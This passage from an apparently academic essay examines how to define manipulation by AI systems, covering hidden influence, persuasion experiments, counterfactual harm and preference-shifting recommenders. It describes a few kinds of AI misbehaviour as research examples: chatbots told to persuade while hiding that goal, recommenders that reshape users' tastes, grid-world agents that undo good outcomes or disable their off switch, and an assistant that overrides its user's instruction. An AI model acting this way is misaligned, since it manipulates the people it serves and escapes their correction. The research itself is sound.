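| its effect on oneself | thinks only the price mattered | yes |
| how it was trained | does not know that it learned from sales | yes |

If only the first row mattered, a label would excuse any technique. If the last row mattered, almost all AI influence would count as covert, since, as Carroll and colleagues point out, even designers do not fully understand how their models behave. Neither result can be right, so a workable definition has to draw the line somewhere among the aim, the technique and the effect.

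Cass Sunstein uses this difficulty to argue against making hiddenness the defining feature of manipulation. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that it need not, because smokers can roughly guess why the warnings are there and how they work. They say the warnings would be a hidden influence if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce them so that smokers would turn to drinking.

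On that reply, the chatbot's technique is probably not hidden if customers expect sales talk to flatter the product, but it probably is if the chatbot detected money worries in the customer's messages and picked the framing to suit them. This seems the most reasonable of the available answers, but it depends on what people expect. As they learn to expect tricks from chatbots, fewer tricks will count as manipulation, even if the tricks work as well as before.

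### Manipulation in the open

Several philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. Robert Noggle gives the example of Satan openly tempting Christ in the wilderness. Anne Barnhill describes a father, Mike, who thinks New York is dangerous and tells his daughter Janice that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. The tactic is obvious, but Janice feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In Moti Gorin's example, Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of Wilson, offers her alcohol and praises drunkenness, without hiding the purpose. Wilson relapses and loses the promotion.

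Klenk adds online cases in which people are aware of the manipulation. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why and tries to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also cites the "roach motel", a service that is easy to join and exhausting to cancel, whose victims often know what is being done to them. Charm and peer pressure, which Klenk also counts as manipulation, can work on people who recognise them. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a blog post, cites a study of such interface designs whose title quotes a user: "I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it."

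Susser and colleagues answer the temptation and guilt cases with a dilemma. If Wilson could not resist, Adams coerced her. If she could resist but did not, she was simply moved by bad reasons, like the drinker whose friends paraded the martinis. Neither half is convincing, because it is odd to say that a craving removed Wilson's acceptable options when Adams left her free not to drink, and just as odd to say that someone who waves alcohol at an alcoholic is offering reasons to evaluate. Susser and colleagues have a stronger position on the roach motel, which they could class as pressure, as they do Uber's queueing, though whether pressure is a kind of manipulation then depends partly on how the word is defined.

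Klenk borrows a case from Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville in which, he holds, nobody was deceived. Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promised good treatment to African American soldiers who deserted. Those soldiers knew the offer was a trick, and the Japanese knew that they knew. White soldiers could not be sure that their African American comrades saw through the offer, and distrust spread until commanders withdrew the African American units. The plan therefore still depended on the white soldiers' ignorance of what their comrades knew.

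Klenk's second argument does not depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices. Suppose a car salesperson plays on a buyer's pride to sell a more expensive model, and the buyer sees through it. The salesperson has done nothing different, yet the behavior no longer counts as manipulation because the buyer was lucky enough to notice. Klenk adds that the view seems to blame victims for not noticing, and encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining the companies responsible.

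The point about luck is a good objection to treating manipulation as a success concept. It has much less force against "manipulative practices", because what a reasonable person should expect of a sales tactic does not depend on whether one buyer noticed it. Klenk considers a similar change, to *attempted* hidden influence, and objects that Susser and colleagues require success. But they mostly judge practices, so they could accept most of this change. The point about blame is weak, since a burglar is just as guilty if the owner could have locked the door. Education is also of some use, if the finding in the title of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) is right. Klenk's main worry is that governments will do nothing beyond education.

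### Careless influence

Klenk proposes to replace hiddenness with carelessness. On this view, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and does not care whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for it. Adams does not care whether Wilson has a reason to drink, or sees one, so Adams manipulates her in full view. The friends with the calorie articles may not be manipulating anyone, provided they chose the articles because they reveal a reason to stay sober. The 2024 paper calls the condition "indifference", a name Klenk had adopted by 2022, because manipulators often plan with great care and are indifferent only to whether people see the reasons.

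Applying the definition means asking why the influencer chose a method. Klenk's example is a meditation app that sends reminders to be mindful. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would have sent them to keep people using the app even if the reminders had not shown users a reason to meditate. Investigators can therefore examine the company's decisions, which are easier to document than the user's state of mind.

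A drawback of the carelessness definition is that it puts the film recommender's two rules in the same class, as incentive and intent did in the one-evening model. The algorithm earns a reward whenever the viewer watches, whether or not the viewer has any reason to, and this is as true when it offers comedies to people who like comedy as when it offers the addictive film. Klenk accepts this kind of result, and says that a recommender set to show whatever holds attention is used manipulatively. The 2021 paper also counts very many ordinary sales as manipulation, but argues that manipulation need not be wrong. That is consistent, but anyone who wants a definition in order to decide which influence to forbid would still need a further test.

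A more modest reply to the cases of open manipulation is to keep covertness but drop the claim that it is essential. Franklin and colleagues call it a good "proxy measure" because more covertness will on average mean more manipulation, with guilt trips among the exceptions. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as a matter of degree. They think reducing it helps whether or not it belongs in the definition of manipulation, because informed people can make better decisions about using a system. A proxy can have exceptions, but it must be measurable, and asking people what they were aware of is a poor way to measure covertness. They may misunderstand the system, and asking whether an AI changed their behaviour may itself prompt them to say yes.

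### A disclosure test

Another way to measure covertness is to ask whether the person would have responded differently had they known the system's policy. In the film model, this takes one more variable, *K*, for whether the viewer knows the policy, with an arrow from *K* to the viewer's response *H*. The influence of an offer *d* depends on the viewer's ignorance if

*H* with *D* = *d* and *K* = "knows" ≠ *H* with *D* = *d* and *K* = "does not know".

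The film has to be the same on both sides of the comparison. Otherwise an algorithm that could detect informed viewers might offer them a different film, and both the film and the viewers' knowledge would differ.

Suppose all four viewers below watch the film when they know nothing about the policy, and three of them prefer drama.

| Offer | What the viewer does on learning the policy | Does the response change? |
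|---|---|---|
| drama, to match taste | shrugs and watches | no |
| drama, to match taste | dislikes being profiled and switches off | yes |
| addictive film | cannot resist and watches anyway | no |
| addictive film | feels used and switches off | yes |

The test gives the expected verdict in the first and last rows but the wrong one in the other two. The viewer who dislikes profiling reacts to the data collection, not the recommendation, so the test counts a helpful offer as covert. As in Zaire's case, the technique still works on the viewer who cannot resist, even when they know about it, so the test misses the problem. Failing the disclosure test is therefore a reason to look more closely at a system, but passing it does not rule out manipulation.

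The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives the influencer a related check. If Claude is influencing someone in a way that it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. A model can apply this check during a conversation, without data on how informed people respond. But the influencer's comfort with disclosure does not always match the effect disclosure would have. A sales chatbot might be comfortable admitting to loss framing, which is ordinary marketing, although many customers would reconsider if they heard about it. A model helping to plan a surprise party would have to keep a secret, but it would have no reason to be ashamed of it.

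### Labels, disclosures and eight weeks of stealth

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, came close to running the disclosure test. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose. The chatbot had no information about which group a participant was in, so it could not adapt, and only the participants' knowledge varied.

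| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| nothing | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no difference because 98–99% of participants realised that they were talking to an AI even without one. Nearly 30% of the group that saw no label remembered seeing one, which is another reason to distrust people's reports of what they were aware of. Hedrih (2026) reports a similar result in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*. In an American experiment, more than 1,500 people read policy messages labelled as the work of an AI or a human expert. Most believed the labels, but the labels did not affect how persuasive the messages were.

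Disclosing the instructions cut the effect roughly in half, so about half of it seems to have depended on people not knowing them. The reason is less clear, because the disclosure combined the aim, the method and the order to conceal, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that they cannot separate the contributions. People may have scrutinised the arguments more closely, as the informed group's higher scores for counterarguing suggest. Some may have taken a dislike to a chatbot with orders to hide something, even though those orders did not make its facts any worse. Disclosure can also make people more receptive, for reasons unrelated to technique. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they believed that it came from an AI.

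The informed group also rated the conversation as more manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. On the hidden-influence view, the chatbot manipulated this group least, because they knew what it was doing. They may have been judging the attempt, which would fit a definition based on practices. Or their idea of manipulation may be closer to Klenk's, which does not require that anyone is fooled.

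Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden and open influence by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

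This is good evidence against the assumption that hidden influence must be more powerful than open influence. But it does not isolate the effect of covertness, because the stealthy chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise while the open conversation was entirely about it, so the two conditions also differed in how much argument people encountered. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they assign people to openly persuasive conversations that a chatbot cannot force on its users. The effects of open persuasion may also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points straight after a conversation to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026.

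These numbers can't determine whether covertness belongs in the definition, because a definition has to classify an influence whatever its size. If manipulation must succeed, the stealthy chatbot manipulated hardly anyone, but if a hidden attempt is enough, it was manipulating people for eight weeks. If carelessness is the test, the classification of both chatbots depends on whether whoever wrote their instructions chose the arguments to show people reasons or only to influence them. We can't learn that by measuring attitude change.

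## Harm and the baseline it is measured against

Harm, the last of the four conditions, concerns whether an influence leaves a person worse off, which is separate from whether they notice it. A customer can see through every trick a sales chatbot uses and still overpay, or miss them all and get a bargain. Judging whether someone is worse off requires a baseline for comparison, and the same influence can count as harmful against one baseline but not against another.

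### The comparative account

The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an act harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this into a formula for structural causal models. The formula compares the act with a default action, which whoever asks about harm has to specify, instead of always comparing it with the act not happening.

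Suppose a system takes action *a* in context *x* and the outcome is *y*. With *ā* for the default action and *U* for the person's utility, the harm is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y* under *ā* = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

where the sum runs over every outcome *y*′ that the default could have produced. Each one contributes the amount by which it would have been better for the person, or zero if it would have been worse, weighted by its probability given what actually happened. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. Because *U* belongs to the person affected, the formula applies whatever the system itself is pursuing.

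Suppose a widower signs up to a companion chatbot. On a ten-point scale, his welfare is 5 on the first day and 4 a year later. With no chatbot, he would have grown lonelier and fallen to 3. A competitor's chatbot, which flatters and charges more, would have brought him down to 2. An honest adviser would have told him to join a choir, and he would have reached 7.

| Baseline | Welfare under the baseline | Harm | Benefit |
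|---|---|---|---|
| his state on the first day | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| no chatbot | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| the competitor's chatbot | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| an honest adviser | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The chatbot did the same things to the same man in every row. It harmed him compared with his first day or with the adviser, and benefited him compared with no chatbot or with the competitor's. (Using his first day as the baseline stretches the formula a little, since no action would have kept him exactly as he was for a year.)

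Richens and colleagues think that whether an action was harmful depends on what it is compared with, just as whether a treatment was effective does. In one of their examples, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would have been happier with them, so on the plain comparative account she harms him. If the default is that he gets no clubs, she only fails to benefit him. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that he gets the clubs, and she harms him by keeping them.

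Bob's payment determines what the default should be, but the widower's case has nothing comparable. The company would presumably choose the competitor's chatbot as the default and a campaigner would choose the honest adviser, and neither would be wrong about cause and effect.

### Averages can hide harm

The default may be uncertain. Suppose that without a chatbot the widower had a one-in-four chance of recovering to 6, and would otherwise have sunk to 2. His average is still 3, but the chatbot's expected harm is now 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and its expected benefit is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The difference of 1 equals the gap between his actual 4 and the average of 3. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

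A system that maximises average welfare will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. The paper illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, but under the second treatment 10% of patients die who would have recovered on their own. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures a similar quantity, the share of people who do worse under the action that is better on average. A recommender could raise its users' average welfare and still score badly on this measure.

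Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a chatbot, so a randomised trial can estimate averages but usually gives only a range for the number of people harmed. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) add a logical problem, using an example with three ways of handling latent tuberculosis and outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
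|---|---|
| no treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who compares the options two at a time, always choosing the one that harms fewer people, can therefore move from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to nothing. Sawant and Stensrud would define harm as a lower expected utility than the standard of care, which gives a consistent ranking. In this case the three options tie, because each has an average rank of 3.5.

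The harm ranking can be circular because the baseline changes with every comparison. If one default stays fixed, each option gets a single harm score, and ranking by those scores cannot produce a circle. Defining harm by expected utility also has a drawback, because the treatment that kills 10% of patients who would have recovered then counts as no more harmful than the one that kills nobody. A harm condition should surely catch a recommender that ruins a few users and mildly pleases the rest, so the counterfactual definition seems worth using despite its difficulties.

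### A default utility and a cause

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility *d* instead of a default action. An act harms a person if:

1. the outcome's utility for the person is lower than *d*;
2. there is an alternative act such that the act, rather than the alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have left the person worse off. In the simplest case, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different under the alternative. But the definition also allows some other variables to be held at their actual values, so an act can count as a cause even when something else would have produced the same result.

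Suppose that *d* is 5 and that the company could have built a chatbot that gave honest advice. The widower's welfare of 4 is below the default, and honest advice would have raised it to 7, so the chatbot harmed him. If the only alternative was to switch the chatbot off, his welfare would have been 3, so the chatbot did not harm him. If *d* is 3, his welfare is above the default and there is no harm, whatever the alternatives. Anyone using the definition therefore has to choose both a default level of welfare and a list of alternatives.

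Beckers and colleagues accept that a judgment of harm depends on the model and the default chosen. In one of their examples, Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and breaks her arm. Whether she harmed Betty depends on whether the model includes a rescue that spares the arm, and on whether the default is a healthy Betty or a drowned one. In another, a diner leaves no tip, which harms the waiter in the United States but not in countries where waiters don't expect tips. Beckers and colleagues say reasonable people can disagree about the default, and that a formal model at least shows what they disagree about.

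They object to default actions, however. A doctor follows clinical guidelines, and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero because the doctor took the default action. Similarly, if the default for recommenders were the industry's usual algorithm, no company that used it would count as harming anyone. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is a point of comparison, not a moral standard, so one could equally well compare the prescription with no treatment. This is a sound defence of the formula, but a company could still choose a default that makes its harm look small. It could do the same with a default utility by setting *d* low.

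Newer work still uses a baseline. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) formalises a causal account of harm, applies it to an AI system's own model of the world, and measures the harm of a decision against a baseline decision.

### When another system would have done it anyway

The comparative account has trouble with pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose a shopper has two shopping assistants on her phone. The first frightens her into buying a useless warranty, which lowers her welfare from 6 to 4. If it hadn't, the second would have sold her the same warranty ten minutes later. Compared with what would have happened otherwise, the first assistant did no harm, and the second did nothing. The account therefore implies that nobody harmed her, even though she lost money on a useless warranty. That can't be right, and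 it would excuse manipulation wherever manipulation is common.

Both formal accounts can avoid this result by keeping the second assistant inactive. Richens and colleagues define a path-specific version of harm, which counts only effects along chosen causal routes. If we leave out the route by which the first assistant's sale prevents the second's, the second assistant stays idle, as it actually did. Without the first assistant's pitch, the shopper would then have stayed at 6, so the harm is 2. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, with *d* at 6, the first assistant's pitch caused a 4 rather than a 6 if we hold fixed that the second assistant sold nothing. The harm is also strict, because without the pitch the second assistant would have made its sale and the shopper would still have ended at 4, which is no worse than what happened.

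The accounts face a harder case if the second system would have done something worse. Suppose it belongs to a fraudster who would have left the shopper at 2. By frightening her into buying the warranty, the first assistant accidentally saved her from the fraud. Richens and colleagues' formulas give a direct harm of 2 and an overall benefit of 2, and Beckers and colleagues' definition gives harm but not strict harm. Now suppose the first assistant belongs to her bank, which saw the fraud coming and frightened her into locking her account, a nuisance that also leaves her at 4. Although the causal model is the same, most people would excuse the bank but not the warranty seller.

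Richens and colleagues discuss a similar pair of cases, a thief who steals $1 before a better thief can steal $2, and someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. They conclude that direct harm and overall harm differ, and that one must decide which to ask about. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose the causal paths has too much freedom to get the answer they want.

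Richens and colleagues respond with a case in which the other definition gives the wrong result. An officer does not swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter, who fires only if there is no rescue attempt, kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The definition allows us to assume that the second sharpshooter would not have fired, so it implies that the officer harmed the soldier, who would have died either way.

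Neither side has a rule that settles every case. In the pair of thefts and in the bank case, the choice between direct and overall harm seems to depend on why the agent acted. Richens and colleagues themselves look at overall harm in the shooting because preventing the torture was the reason for the shot. If the choice does depend on the agent's reason, we sometimes have to judge intent before we can judge harm, and the two are less independent than a list of four conditions suggests.

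### Baselines for a person who changes

A single welfare score works only if everyone agrees how to rate the person's situation. Agreement is hard when a system has changed what the person wants, because the rating may depend on those wants. Researchers on recommender systems have therefore tended to measure how far someone's preferences have moved from a baseline and to treat a large distance as a warning. Four baselines are common, and each flags some harmless changes and misses some harmful ones.

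| Baseline | The person is compared with | Wrongly counts as harm | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial state | themselves at the start | learning, recovering, growing up | keeping someone stuck who would have moved on |
| absence of the system | themselves with the system switched off and the rest of the world carrying on | honest help that was less good than whatever it replaced | exploiting someone whose other options are bad |
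| natural evolution | the preferences they would have developed without the system | drawing someone out of a slide into gambling | leading someone down a slide they were already on |
| trusted default policy | themselves under a policy that somebody vouches for | doing better than the default | any harm that the default also does |

A person's initial state, such as their preferences when they opened an account, is the easiest baseline to measure but the hardest to defend. Carroll and colleagues point out that people change without being manipulated, and that a news recommender that keeps someone informed is supposed to change their beliefs. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence from psychology and economics that preferences shift with age, hunger and approaching deadlines. Choosing also changes preferences, since people often come to like what they picked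 more and what they rejected less.

If the baseline is switching the system off, as in the second row, the comparison includes everything that would replace it, including rival systems. The natural evolution baseline is meant to isolate the person's own development, but that development may be bad even without a machine's influence. Carroll and colleagues ask how to treat users who would have drifted to the left, to the right or to the extremes on their own. Using that drift as the baseline is a political decision that the formula does not make explicit.

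Using a trusted default policy as the baseline makes the choice of baseline explicit, because somebody has to write the policy down. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may shift a person's preferences relative to a reference policy, and they think the right reference depends on the person's culture and stage of development. This is sensible, but it means that the same recommendation could count as harmless to an adult and harmful to a teenager.

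### Estimating natural change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict, before a recommender goes live, how users' preferences would evolve naturally. Their ideal baseline was the preferences someone would develop with direct access to all content and the capacity to take it in. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they instead used a user whose recommender picks items at random.

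The method has three steps. First, a neural network learns from past records of what users saw and chose, and estimates how their preferences change. The trained network then simulates the same users under a new recommender and under a random one. The last step is to estimate how much the items users chose under the new recommender would have been worth to them with the preferences they would have had under the random one. If the items are worth much less by that standard, the new recommender has moved users' preferences far from their natural course.

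The test used only simulated users, with 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users behave more predictably around 80 and 270 degrees, so that a recommender could increase engagement by shifting their tastes there. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole history. The researchers then retrained the long-term recommender with an objective that also rewarded recommendations users would value under their initial and natural preferences.

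| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but judged by users' natural preferences, what they chose had slightly negative value. Retraining reduced engagement by about 30%. It also greatly improved the other two scores, as expected, since the new objective included them.

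When the researchers trained the recommenders using the network's estimates instead of the users' true dynamics, the penalised recommender had a true total across the three scores of 15.52, against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The network estimated these totals at 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the unpenalised, manipulative recommender was about twice the true value, which a company relying on such estimates would need to know.

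The researchers acknowledged the limits of this 2022 proof of concept. They had to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, they built the environment to reward manipulation, and they expected real users to be more complicated.

The random recommender is also a questionable substitute for no recommender. It removes the algorithm's choices, but Carroll and colleagues concede that a random feed still affects what people think is available. In the simulation, users under the random recommender also drifted, in the opposite direction from users of the other two recommenders.

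In the later survey, Carroll and colleagues list other possible meanings of "no recommender": a feed in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. A chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most. Comparison with a competitor's recommender makes a company look good if the competitor's is bad enough, as it did for the widower's chatbot. With no platform, the baseline depends on what the person would have done instead, such as reading or using a different app. None of these is the neutral state that the word "natural" suggests.

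### When the baseline becomes a penalty

A designer can use a baseline to judge a finished system, or to penalise the system during training for moving people away from it. The penalty gives the system an incentive to keep people near the baseline, which may mean stopping them from changing.

The problem first came up in work on robots and other agents that cause accidental damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, trained simple agents in small grid worlds. At each step an agent received

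*r* − *β* × *d*(current state, baseline state)

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. They compared three baselines.

The starting state is the world as the agent found it. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent's only task is to walk to a goal. Under two of the three ways of measuring *d*, the agent made a detour to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. A recommender with this penalty would gain by hiding a new subject from a user who was becoming curious about it.

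The inaction baseline compares the world with how it would have been had the agent done nothing from the beginning. The agent then has no reason to stop the customer eating the sushi, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. In another test, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Under several versions of the penalty, it lifted the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Similarly, an app might earn a reward when a smoker quits and a penalty for every day the user differs from the smoker they would have been. Once it had the reward, it would gain from a relapse. Penalising distance from natural evolution has the same flaw, because it compares the person with a life in which the system never acted.

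Stepwise inaction compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at just its last step. The agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes it, and has no reason to undo it afterwards. This baseline avoided both bad behaviours in the tests, provided that the penalty also counted delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues give an example where it would still fail. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A companion chatbot that has made someone dependent is in a similar position. If going silent would cause real distress, almost any message looks harmless by comparison, including one that deepens the dependence.

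Carroll and colleagues recognised that their penalised recommender might keep people's preferences static, and said they did not want this. As a hedge, they gave equal weight to current, initial and natural preferences, which weakens the incentive to stop preferences from changing but does not remove it.

One way to avoid this problem is to penalise only changes for the worse. Richens and colleagues' formula does this, because the "max" sets the contribution to zero whenever the person is better off than under the default. An agent that subtracts this harm from its objective has no reason to stop a smoker from quitting. But it must know that quitting is better, and researchers measured distances from a baseline largely to avoid having to say which changes are good. Penalising only losses may have other drawbacks too. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests of the inaction baseline, agents whose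 penalty counted only losses disabled their own off switch, while agents whose penalty counted every change did not.

### Whether harm belongs in the definition

The usual argument for leaving harm out of the definition is that manipulation can be beneficial, and Carroll and colleagues use organ donation as their example. If people are registered as donors unless they opt out, registrations rise sharply, mostly because changing a default takes effort. The policy relies on inertia and gives people no reasons to donate, yet many people think it is a good one. A definition that requires harm probably does not cover it.

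One reply is that lost autonomy is itself a harm, so the donor form leaves people worse off by settling something they should have decided themselves. The formal accounts can represent this harm. In Richens and colleagues' formula, utility depends on the action as well as the outcome, so one can subtract some amount whenever a system achieves its result by bypassing a person's judgement, but one must also decide how much to subtract.

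The reply may make the harm condition redundant, because if bypassing someone's judgement is always a harm, every influence that does so meets the condition automatically. *Alignment of Language Agents* comes close to this position. Carroll and colleagues read the three causes it lists, such as bypassed deliberation, as specific notions of harm, although none of them concerns outcomes.

Measuring lost autonomy also needs a baseline. Like an opt-out form, an opt-in form uses inertia, but to keep people off the register. The obvious neutral baseline is a form that makes everybody tick yes or no. Compared with that, both defaults reduce autonomy somewhat, and the opt-out form stands out only because it changes the result in a direction that somebody wanted.

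A simpler difficulty with the example is that most people who benefit from organ donation are not the ones filling in the form. The harm condition depends on whether the influenced person is worse off, and a registered donor may be neither better nor worse off. Counting the recipients as well would mean judging whether the policy is good overall, which is a different question from whether it manipulates anyone.

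The practical reason to include harm in the definition is that a definition without it may cover far more than anyone wants to forbid. But if a company used the donor form's trick to sign customers up for a magazine they will never read, the two forms would work on people in the same way and differ only in their results. If the definition requires harm, one form is manipulative and the other is not, and nobody could tell which by studying how the forms work. A tester would have to wait for the results and then agree on a baseline for measuring harm.

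It therefore seems better to leave harm out of the test for manipulation and use it to judge how serious the manipulation is and whether to prohibit it. A baseline is still needed, but a dispute about it would then be about how bad the magazine form is, since the form's use of inertia would already be established.

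## What the person would endorse, and which version of the person is asked

People seem able to judge for themselves whether an influence left them worse off. Many would say that influence is legitimate if the person approves of it, or would approve after thinking it over. On this view, the organ donor form is acceptable if the people it registers are content to be donors. The magazine form is not, because hardly anyone is glad to be subscribed to something they will never read. This test doesn't let the company pick a flattering baseline, and it doesn't require a theory of welfare.

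Influence can also produce the person's approval. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. But the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries raises her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her instruction and supports a fast-food habit. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who gave the instruction would have been horrified. A test based on Alice's approval therefore gives different results depending on when we ask her.

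### A model in which the judge can change

Reinforcement learning usually models decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the state of the world, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The same reward function applies at every step, so using it to represent what a person wants assumes that their wants never change.

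Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person;
- *A*, the actions open to the system;
- *T*, which gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action;
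- *R*(θ), a reward function for each cognitive state θ.

A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person rates the system's actions, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. *R*(θ) is what a good method of learning rewards would extract from the person in that state, roughly the ratings they would give if asked. In each state, the person can rate every step, including steps that happen when they are in a different state. The model can therefore represent someone who objects now to what a system might do to them later, even if they would enjoy it by then.

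Influence in this model means changing the course of the person's cognitive states from what it would have been had the system done nothing. With π for the system's policy and *H* for the number of steps, a policy influences the person if

P(θ at steps 0 to *H* − 1 under π) ≠ P(θ at steps 0 to *H* − 1 under inaction).

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person. This is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. For example, a system whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible gains nothing by changing anyone's mind, but if its random behaviour happens to change people's minds, the objective still creates an incentive for influence. They chose the broad definition because side effects on people can be harmful.

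They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. When such a policy exists, it is a natural choice because all versions of the person agree on it. Otherwise, someone has to decide which versions' ratings count, and the model includes no rule for deciding.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is a system that can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob never wants to see such material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped being one.

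Exposure is worth −100 to the original Bob and +100 to the influenced Bob. The totals below assume that doing nothing is worth 10 to the original Bob and −100 to the influenced Bob. These values come from a second example in the paper, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. Bob starts in his original state, and the system acts three times.

| Whose ratings count | Expose Bob at all three steps | Do nothing at all three steps | Better policy |
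|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | expose |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | do nothing |
| Bob as he ends up | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | expose |

The verdicts don't depend on the exact value of 10. Anything between −100 and 33 gives the same three.

In the bottom row, the two totals come from different versions of Bob. If the system exposes him, he gives the final rating as a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing, the original Bob gives it. A system that maximises the final rating can therefore raise its score by changing Bob. Exposure scores higher even with one step instead of three, at 100 against 10 for inaction.

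Rating each moment as it happens seems safer because it counts the original Bob's objection, but it does so only once, so later ratings can outweigh it. With two steps, exposure totals 0 and inaction 20, so the system leaves Bob alone. With three steps, exposure scores higher, and with ten it leads by 800 to 100. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic models in which the person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the influenced one. If the system can earn a higher long-run average from the influenced person than it could ever earn without influencing them, influence becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead.

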